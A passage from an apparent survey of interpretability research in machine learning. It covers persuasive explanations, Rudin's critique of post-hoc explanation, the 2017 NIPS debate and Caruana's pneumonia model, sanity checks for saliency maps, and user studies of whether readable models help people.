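This definition lets us rank procedures that serve the same target. Dhurandhar and colleagues argued that without the link to performance, anything could count as an explanation of anything else. But the definition measures help, not understanding. In the medical example nobody had to understand anything, and a procedure that gave the target the right answers would have an excellent δ. For users who take no action on an explanation, they suggested measuring satisfaction or confidence in the complex model, but a bad explanation can raise both.

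### Explanations that persuade

*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017), another paper at the Sydney workshop, illustrated this danger with a 1978 psychology experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in. When they said they were in a rush, 94% did. When they said "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% did. The experiment shows that agreement is poor evidence of a good explanation, though it doesn't show that an empty reason would satisfy someone refused a loan, since a few photocopies are a small favour.

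Weller distinguished an explanation's audience from its beneficiary. When Amazon explains why it recommends a product, the customer is the audience, but Amazon benefits if the customer buys. Such an explanation can mislead even if it is true, because the company can choose the most convenient of many true explanations.

True information can also do harm when no one is using it to manipulate others. In an example Weller took from traffic research, six drivers each choose the quickest route, and every trip takes 83 units of time. When the drivers learn of an extra road, they crowd onto the same stretches, and every trip takes 92.

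*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017), presented at the NIPS symposium that December, argued that tests on people could make the problem worse. Herman called an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that accuracy to suit the user. People tend to trust explanations that agree with what they already believe. If researchers score explanations by users' trust, methods that confirm users' beliefs will score best, journals and conferences will publish them, and other researchers will copy them without knowing why they did well.

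Herman proposed two remedies. One is to build the explanation in two steps, for example by fitting a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cutting it to 10, so that researchers can measure what the simplification cost. The other is to put users' expectations into the formula that the explanation method minimizes, as an explicit penalty:

C × Σ (user's expected prediction − explanation's prediction)²

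C runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. If a loan officer expects a 20% risk of default and the explanation gives 80%, that case adds 0.36 × C to the penalty. The penalty still biases the explanation toward the user's beliefs, but researchers can see how strongly. To use the penalty, they would have to find out what each user expects, which Herman admitted is expensive. Herman's category of persuasion is also very broad, since it covers honest simplification as well as flattery. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment.

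*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (Offert, 2017) raised a related doubt about pictures of what a unit in an image network responds to. Researchers make these pictures by searching for the image that activates the unit most. The raw result often looks like noise, so they steer the search toward natural-looking images. Part of what viewers recognize therefore comes from the steering.

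Offert's main example was a Yahoo network for detecting pornography. Gabriel Goh had generated images the network scored as least pornographic, which showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Goh thought the training data probably included such scenes as examples of safe images. Offert objected that "not pornographic" has no natural picture, and that Yahoo had built a particular idea of it into the model. But the example also supports visualization, because Goh's pictures exposed this choice. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) later found in an experiment that synthetic images of this kind helped people predict a network's activations, but that natural images helped more.

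### Interpretable to whom?

The same symposium included a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability. Lipton (2017) criticized both sides in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* The title is a line that researchers often used to justify their work, but Lipton complained that few of them had asked doctors what they would accept. Some demands may be impossible to meet. If borrowers want the decision maker to understand what a loan is, no explanation of a model trained on past loans will satisfy them. Sceptics say that people can't explain their own decisions either, but Lipton doubted that any of these sceptics had stopped asking other people for reasons.

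Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, a paper for the third WHI, set out who might want an explanation. They identified six roles. In the case of a loan:

- creators build the system, and want to improve it;
- operators, such as counter staff, enter the applicant's details and pass on the result;
- executors, such as senior staff, set the policy for decisions;
- decision-subjects are the applicants;
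- data-subjects are the past applicants whose records trained the model;
- examiners, such as regulators, investigate it.

These people's goals can conflict. An applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender may worry that applicants will game the system if they know. The conflict is sharper in the paper's military scenario, where the decision-subject is a person whom an army intends to kill or capture, and who wants to know how to avoid detection. An explanation that helps someone in one role can work against someone in another, so a single interpretability score for such a system would mean little.

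Later researchers found the roles too crude. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argued that such schemes confuse what people know with what they need. An auditor, for example, may want the same detail about individual cases as a developer, without the developer's training. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied industry practitioners and found that what counted as interpretable depended on their roles, but also on negotiation between them as a model moved from conception to use.

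### Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) made the more radical argument that, because explanations are unreliable, researchers should stop explaining black boxes for decisions such as bail or medical treatment and instead build models that people can read. An early version of the paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2018.

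Rudin first argues that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. If they matched the black box perfectly, people could use them instead of the black box. If they match it 90% of the time, a tenth of them are wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model, meant to explain the first, could reproduce its predictions fairly well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", although the first model never uses race. Rudin thought the news organization ProPublica had made this kind of mistake when it accused COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, of depending on race.

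The second argument is that black boxes are usually unnecessary. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS found three rules that were about as accurate. They predict rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Readers can see that one rule singles out young men, and they may well object to it.

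Rudin also suggested why simple models might often do well. If many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. Rudin called this group of models the Rashomon set and presented this explanation as a theory that still needed confirmation.

Rudin therefore suggested a possible law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

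An explanation can be incomplete without being false, which weakens the argument about fidelity. "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" is exactly true of a black box if the lender has rerun the model with that change and got an approval. Rudin replied that such statements don't help a judge or lender take account of facts outside the database. This limitation is serious for the person making the decision, but matters less to an applicant who wants to know what to change. Imperfect explanations can also help engineers find faults, as some of the LIME experiments showed.

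COMPAS is a doubtful example too. Rudin noted that it is not a machine-learning model and would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison with CORELS is therefore good evidence against secrecy in the courts, but it is little evidence that simple models can replace deep networks. Rudin's evidence for that was thinner. She cited image networks that compare parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a certain sparrow, and that were about as accurate as ordinary networks. But the earlier layers of such a network still determine what counts as similar, and people can't read those layers directly.

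Weller feared that people would game a fully public system. Rudin answered that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since people should have to become more creditworthy to raise their credit scores. Lipton's 2016 paper gives a counterexample in which borrowers improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. A lender could stop using the debt ratio, but might lose accuracy.

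Weller had also made a more basic argument against a general preference for readable models. Transparency is often a means to another goal, such as safety. If self-driving cars pass demanding tests and almost never crash, insisting on full understanding could lead to more deaths. This argument is strongest where people can measure the outcome quickly and agree on what counts as failure. It is weaker for bail decisions, because a court never learns whether a person it detained would have reoffended.

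### What later researchers left open

By 2019 these writers agreed that a claim of interpretability means little without a stated purpose or audience. Even Rudin, who wanted the strictest rules, wrote that there could be no all-purpose definition. Disputes over terms continued, and researchers later used "mechanistic" in four different senses.

Rudin's proposed law was not enacted. *Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) describes a strict form of it, in which the user of a black box would have to prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This would be very hard to prove, because someone might later find a better interpretable model. The same survey cites research showing that companies often use explanations only for internal troubleshooting. In those cases, the explanations never reached the judges, patients and borrowers whom much of the dispute had been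 about.

Researchers are still working out how to suit explanations to their audience. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) focused on text explanations with features that experts can interpret. The team included members of departments of surgery, cardiovascular medicine and astronomy, so experts were easier to consult than in the work that Lipton criticized in 2017.

The conflict that Herman described is also unresolved. *SketchXplain* (2026), which explains image classifiers with sketches, sets three goals for a visual explanation: simplicity, quick understanding, and coherence with both the evidence and users' beliefs. When a model has learned something that its users don't believe, an explanation can't agree with both the model and those beliefs.

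## The 2017 debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability

The NIPS Symposium on Interpretable Machine Learning, where Lipton, Herman and Offert presented their papers, met in Long Beach, California, on 7 December 2017. Wilson and colleagues list 25 papers from the meeting, on subjects including stress in plants and Amazon's catalogue. People remembered the meeting for a debate on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and taught at New York University, argued that it is not. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research disagreed, drawing on a hospital study from the 1990s.

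NeurIPS's entry for the event, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), leaves out the exact wording of the motion, which side Simard argued, and a fourth speaker, reportedly Kilian Weinberger. Caruana and Simard were two of the symposium's five organizers. Caruana also moderated its other panel, which included Lipton, according to NeurIPS's *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017). A recording of the debate is on YouTube, and datapythonista's *My NIPS write up* links to it and describes how excited people were. But many later arguments about the debate relied on second-hand summaries, some from Twitter.

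### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Their paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. The researchers described each patient with 46 facts, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

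The most accurate models in the wider project were neural networks, but the team decided against using them on patients. The reason was the pattern in Lipton's asthma example, which could lead a hospital to send patients with asthma home. Another program had learned from the same kind of data that asthma lowers risk:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalled asking the project's doctors about this rule. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

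The researchers were fairly sure that the networks had learned the pattern too. They could have removed it, for example by retraining a network without asthma patients, but they had no way to know what else the network had learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) gives the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, a linear model for predicting probabilities. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

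How much accuracy they gave up depends on the dataset. A common measure is AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one pneumonia dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the difference was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues used another measure, the share of predicted survivors who died, and found all eight methods within 1% of one another.

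### How an additive model exposed the pattern

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, a method that statisticians invented in the 1980s. They used a version called GA2M, which also allows for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p, g converts it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and β0 is a baseline. Each curve f_j gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each f_ij gives the extra contribution of two features together. The model needs such a term for age and cancer because risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest. If every f_j is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

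The program first fits a curve for each feature, using many small decision trees, and then looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. With the 46 single features, that made 56 terms, each of which a doctor can view as a graph or a heat map.

Suppose a 45-year-old with asthma arrives breathing fast. The baseline and the number for age below come from the published model, and the other numbers are invented.

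| Term | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 |
| Fast breathing | +0.40 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.10 |
| Asthma | −0.40 |
| Total | −2.37 |

The predicted probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^2.37), or about 9%, so a hospital that sends home everyone below 10% would send this patient home. A doctor who reads the table can see that the asthma term lowers the predicted risk. The doctor can set that term to zero, which raises the prediction to 12%, or to +0.40, which raises it to 17%. Either change keeps the patient in hospital. But the doctor has to choose the number without help from the data, because everyone in the study was a hospital patient.

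The real model had learned the asthma pattern, as expected. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but said this needed investigation. The curve for heart rate revealed a different problem. The database used zero for both normal and missing values, so the recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients.

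Reading the model did not require a loss of accuracy. Caruana and colleagues reported these AUC scores for pneumonia deaths and for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
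| LogitBoost (many decision trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readmission model is a weaker example of interpretability. It used 3,956 features and had more than 4,000 terms, too many to check one by one. Caruana and colleagues instead showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Such a list helps a doctor understand a high score, but it would omit an error like the dangerous one in the pneumonia model, which was a term that lowered risk.

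The asthma term is right for some purposes. Caruana pointed out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would predict its costs better by keeping the term, because asthma patients did survive more often.

### Testing against understanding

LeCun argued that people care less about interpretability than they claim. Barry and Charpentier (2022) report in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* that he gave the example of a choice between a perfectly interpretable model that is 90% accurate and a black box that is 99% accurate. People always choose the black box, he said, because they want "some sort of reassurance" that the model works. Barry and Charpentier's wording may not be exact. They also attribute to the debate a sentence about self-driving cars that comes from the abstract by Wilson and colleagues.

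LeCun thought that reassurance should come from testing. According to a viewer of the recording, LeCun compared models to medicines such as aspirin, which people used without knowing how it worked until about 1970. LeCun made the same case later in a conversation with the physician Eric Topol, quoted in *AI in Healthcare*, an article by the medical software company Nabla: "Testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is." LeCun made a similar argument in another dispute at the 2017 conference, after Ali Rahimi compared machine-learning practice to alchemy. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

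Caruana answered that the usual test would not have revealed the fault in the pneumonia model. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive treatment and 20% would die at home (both figures are invented). The researchers split their hospital records at random into a training set and a test set, so the death rate for asthma patients is about 5% in both. A model that predicts 5% for them looks accurate on the test set, however large that set is. The error appears when a hospital acts on the prediction and sends the patients home.

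Four months before the debate, in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) asked an audience to imagine a model trained on data from a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95. Caruana said a hospital could not safely use it unless an expert could first understand and edit it, because most data contain "unexpected landmines". Caruana added that collecting the right data would often be unethical. To collect it for asthma, researchers would have to withhold treatment from people they believed to be in danger.

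This is a good objection to relying on a test set, but a weaker one to LeCun's comparison with medicine. A test set only checks predictions against old records. In a clinical trial of the pneumonia model, some hospitals would follow its advice and others would not, and researchers would compare the deaths. Such a trial could reveal the asthma problem without anyone understanding the model. Cooper and colleagues had wanted validation "preferably through randomized trials". But the trial would find the fault by harming patients, and might miss it if few of them had asthma. Reading the model first is cheaper and safer, though it can't prove that the model has no other faults.

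Better data could also fix the problem. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a feature related to the patients' treatment, after which the model would probably learn that asthma by itself raises the risk. But someone has to suspect the problem before knowing which feature to add, and the pneumonia researchers suspected it because they had read a rule.

After the debate, a statistician criticized LeCun online based on a Twitter summary that misquoted him and made his position look weaker than it was. The summary had apparently made clinical trials sound like giving people drugs and hoping that not too many would die, whereas researchers design trials to limit harm and stop them when too many patients die. Someone who had watched the recording replied that LeCun had described testing in stages, starting with animals, and had mentioned stopping trials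 early.

The statistician's better argument was that the need for interpretability depends on how easily researchers can get new data. If they can get almost unlimited data for free, as with a program that plays Go, they can test the program until they trust it and don't need to interpret it. If each new observation costs money or puts someone at risk, they need some way to judge whether a prediction makes sense. The critic added that predictive AI had so far shown little of the careful design and ethics of clinical trials. A company that uses LeCun's aspirin comparison to justify not explaining its model should therefore be willing to run the equivalent of a drug trial.

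LeCun's claim therefore holds for systems that developers can test repeatedly under real conditions of use, and whose failures are visible and do little harm. Caruana's applies to models that learn from records of past decisions and then help make new ones, such as hospital admissions. Loans are similar, since a bank sees repayments only from applicants it approved. In these cases a high score on old records may be poor evidence of what will happen when someone acts on the model's predictions.

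Caruana's remedy applies to fewer cases than the warning does. An additive model works well with a moderate number of features that have plain meanings, such as age or blood pressure. An image network takes pixels as input, and a curve for one pixel would mean nothing to a doctor. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* (2018), Caruana proposed using readable models to study what a deep network had learned. Such a model is a post-hoc explanation, so it can be wrong about the network in the ways Rudin described.

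### The explainability challenge

The organizers also launched a competition at the symposium, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, ran it with Google and academics from five universities. FICO supplied real applications for home equity credit lines, which are loans secured on a borrower's house. Teams had to build a model that predicted who would repay, and explain both the model as a whole and its individual predictions.

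IBM won first place with a model made of two rules, each with three conditions. Dennis Wei, who had co-written the paper on two-level rules at the first WHI, helped create the program that found the rules. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes IBM's explanation software, the rules were right on 72% of applications, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind.

To judge the entries, FICO gave the explanations to data scientists who knew the field, hid the model's predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. FICO also timed them. This is close to the human-grounded test that Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed, and it suits a model that a person can work through mentally. The test doesn't measure whether a rejected applicant would understand the decision, or whether an expert would notice a fault like the asthma rule.

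Teams from Duke and New York University also won awards. The Duke team, which included Rudin, received a separate recognition prize. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team explains that it saw no reason to build a black box because most methods perform about equally well on this kind of data. Its model combines related facts about an applicant into a few smaller scores, then adds those up.

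Rudin and Joanna Radin later described a team that broke the rules. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, which summarizes their article, the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and one team sent a readable model instead. The announcement that Data Science Central published does not support this. The stated requirement was "both high accuracy and explainability", which a readable model can meet, and IBM's winning entry was readable too. But most entrants seem to have assumed that they needed a black box. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), also from Rudin's group, reports that the vast majority built one and explained it. FICO itself concluded that the winners had shown complex algorithms to be explainable, although IBM's entry was just two short rules.

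These results suggest that LeCun's choice between 90% and 99% is not typical of this kind of data. On the loan applications the choice was between 72% and 74%, and on the pneumonia records GA2M scored slightly higher than both tree-based models. Rudin went further and called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, and *Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* found no scientific evidence for a general trade-off. Caruana was more cautious and still wrote in 2018 that the most accurate models are usually hard to understand.

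Interpretable models sometimes predict less well than black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model reached 0.900. The additive model used splines, which are smooth curves, and Caruana had warned in 2017 that splines tend to be too smooth. Curves built from small trees might have closed some of the gap.

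## Testing explanations on models and on people, 2018–2022

By the end of 2017 researchers had many ways to explain a neural network but few ways to tell whether an explanation was any good. The workshop *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, held at NIPS in the same week as the debate, was subtitled "Now what?" Its organizers conceded in the abstract on NeurIPS's website that the usefulness of the methods in practice "still needs to be demonstrated". Klaus-Robert Müller gave the *Opening Remarks* (2017) and Been Kim gave *Invited Talk 1* (2017). Within a year Kim had helped develop a test that some popular methods failed, and Müller later co-wrote a critique of it.

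### How a saliency map is computed

The simplest saliency map is a gradient map. An image classifier gives each label a score, S, and the gradient of a pixel is the rate at which S changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A program can compute the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, then shade each pixel by its gradient.

Take an invented network that looks at an image of two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. It has two hidden units:

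h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂)

The score S = 2h₁ − h₂ is 0.5. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises h₁ by 0.02 and h₂ by 0.01, so S rises by 0.03 and the gradient is 3. Brightening the second pixel by 0.01 lowers S by 0.05, so its gradient is −5.

On real photographs, gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks, and researchers have proposed many variants. "Gradient × input" multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank, usually black, image to the real one, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at each hidden unit on the way back. In the example, h₂ lowers the score, so guided backpropagation ignores it and gives the pixels 4 and −2.

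Grad-CAM, a method from the 2016 NIPS workshop, follows the gradient back only to the network's last convolutional layer, so its map is coarse. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying that map by the guided backpropagation map.

Guided maps look better than plain gradient maps, but Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this doesn't make them better explanations, and that the correct map is usually unknown.

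### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a way to test a saliency map without knowing the correct one. A map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back toward the input. After each stage they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. They did the same with smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

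In the two-pixel network, suppose that the output weights change from 2 and −1 to 1 and −3:

| Map | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, −5 | −1, −10 |
| Gradient × input | 3, −2.5 | −1, −5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4, −2 | 2, −1 |

The values in the guided map have only halved. Programs usually rescale a map before displaying it, so a user would see the same picture. This is partly luck in such a small network, since random weights with the opposite signs would have changed the guided map too.

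The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain this. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed. The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input were mixed. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several stages of randomization, but whether each pixel counted for or against the label became random almost immediately.

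In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. On new images such a network can only guess, because it has learned no connection between the shape of a zero and the label "0". The guided backpropagation map still marked most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compared shuffling the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stays the same after this can't have explained how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

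They also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A viewer who sees a dog's outline light up may conclude that the network has recognized the dog, when the map has only traced the edges in the photograph.

### What critics of the test replied

The same team had presented an earlier version of the test in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They attributed its poor result to two choices in the analysis.

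One choice was how to treat black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, and integrated gradients with a black starting image always gives those pixels a score of zero, so two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels whatever the networks have learned. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers reach a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are zero. The other choice was to drop the signs, so a pixel that counted for the label looked the same as one that counted against it. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the random network fell to zero.

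Adebayo and colleagues took this objection into account in the full paper and reported results with and without signs, so their verdict on integrated gradients is mixed. The objection defends the numbers better than the pictures, because someone who looks at a map without signs can still mistake a random network for a trained one. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and did not claim that the maps were trustworthy.

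Yona and Greenfeld objected to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a sensible map of almost any network will highlight it. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its map of the trained network highlighted the espresso while its map of a random network highlighted both photographs.

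This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the model to some extent. But that is little help to most people who want to explain a classifier, because they have ordinary photographs of one object, and on those the guided map looked the same for a random network as for a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld accepted that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on it, but they concluded that the test was too weak to be used for choosing between methods.

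*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber, Müller and colleagues, 2022) compared the randomization test with one in which a program blurs the parts of an image that a map marks as important and measures how far the network's score falls. Several members of the team had worked on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which does poorly on the randomization test. On the blurring test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, so the two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders.

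Part of the reason is that the randomization test rewards noise. One common index of similarity between two maps, A and B, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is 1 for identical maps and about 0.005 for two maps of pure noise, whose covariance is zero. A method that produces random noise would therefore score very well on the test, and gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise.

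Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of the network as it was. When Binder and colleagues randomized only the upper layers of an image network, a lake surface that had been irrelevant stayed irrelevant, because the lower layers barely responded to it and so passed on little information about it. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. But this explains the original result less well, since guided backpropagation maps did not change even when every layer was random.

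Together, the replies support a narrower use of the test than its first readers made of it. Users should be suspicious of a map that stays the same after someone scrambles the whole network, at least for images like the ones tested, but a map that changes may be either faithful or noise.

Researchers kept using the test anyway. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it on a new image classifier, and others have applied the idea to mechanistic interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions that people may be able to name. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that, in many settings, the usual quality scores were about as high as for trained models.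 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the method beats random baselines. Doubts about saliency maps also helped make "mechanistic" attractive as a separate label.

### Do readable models help people?

A map can pass every test of this kind and still be useless to the person looking at it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether interpretability helps people. They used a model that nearly everyone would call interpretable, a linear model that predicts apartment prices in New York.

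The main experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online. Most were assigned at random to one of four groups, and a fifth group had no model. The four groups differed in whether the model used two features of the apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and in whether participants saw its weights or only its predictions. The two versions of the model were almost equally accurate and gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test.

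After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could therefore measure three things:

- how well people could predict the model, from the gap between their guess and its prediction;
- how closely they followed it, from the gap between its prediction and their own estimate;
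- whether they corrected its mistakes, from the same gap on apartments where the model was badly wrong.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, as the researchers had expected. But they didn't follow the model any more closely than participants who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed that one. Participants who had a model did better than those without one, and would have done better still by copying its predictions.

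The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers had invented it to exploit a flaw in the model, which added $350,000 to the predicted price for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The three bathrooms therefore added $1,050,000. People who saw the model's weights could have worked this out, but they corrected the mistake less than those who didn't see them.

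The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and cut the prices to about the level of the rest of the country. They suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd apartment. Two further experiments support this. In one, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups nearly disappeared.

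The experiment with 1,000 people also used another measure of how much a model influences its users, called weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ meaningfully between the simplest readable model and the eight-feature black box.

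These results count against the claim that people catch errors in a model if they can read it. Caruana's pneumonia study is still good evidence for the claim when experts inspect a model for problems. The participants here were lay people who earned $2.50 and judged one apartment after another. A loan officer with a queue of applications may be more like these participants than like those experts.

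### Data scientists and their tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who had the training that the earlier participants lacked. That lack of training might explain the earlier results. The team included Caruana, as well as Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach from the apartment study.

They first interviewed six data scientists about problems they met at work. Then they built six such problems into a task based on American census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the model, six of them with a tool for additive models and five with SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion:

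| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The model's data dated from 1994 | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Someone had filled in missing ages with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two features gave the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours fell into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

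The missing ages resemble the fault that Krause and colleagues had found in glucose readings. The graph had a spike at age 38, which one participant accepted: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their understanding of the graphs at an average of 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

Eleven people from one company are too few to generalize from, so Kaur and colleagues also ran a survey, which gave them 197 usable responses. They showed about half of the respondents false explanations, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. People who saw the false explanations had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Few people in any group voiced suspicion, and across all the groups about two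 thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

People using the additive model answered more questions correctly than people using SHAP and found the task less tiring. This supports Caruana's preference for readable models, but the tools differed in both their underlying models and their graphs, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Kaur (2024) cited several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused such tools or trusted them too much.

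### Who sees the explanations

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) asked who received explanations outside the laboratory. They interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organizations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they needed. The other thirty or so described how their organizations had used such tools.

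Most explanations went to the engineers who built the model and wanted to find faults in it. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples, five for engineers and the other three for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None was for a borrower, a patient or anyone else the model was used to assess.

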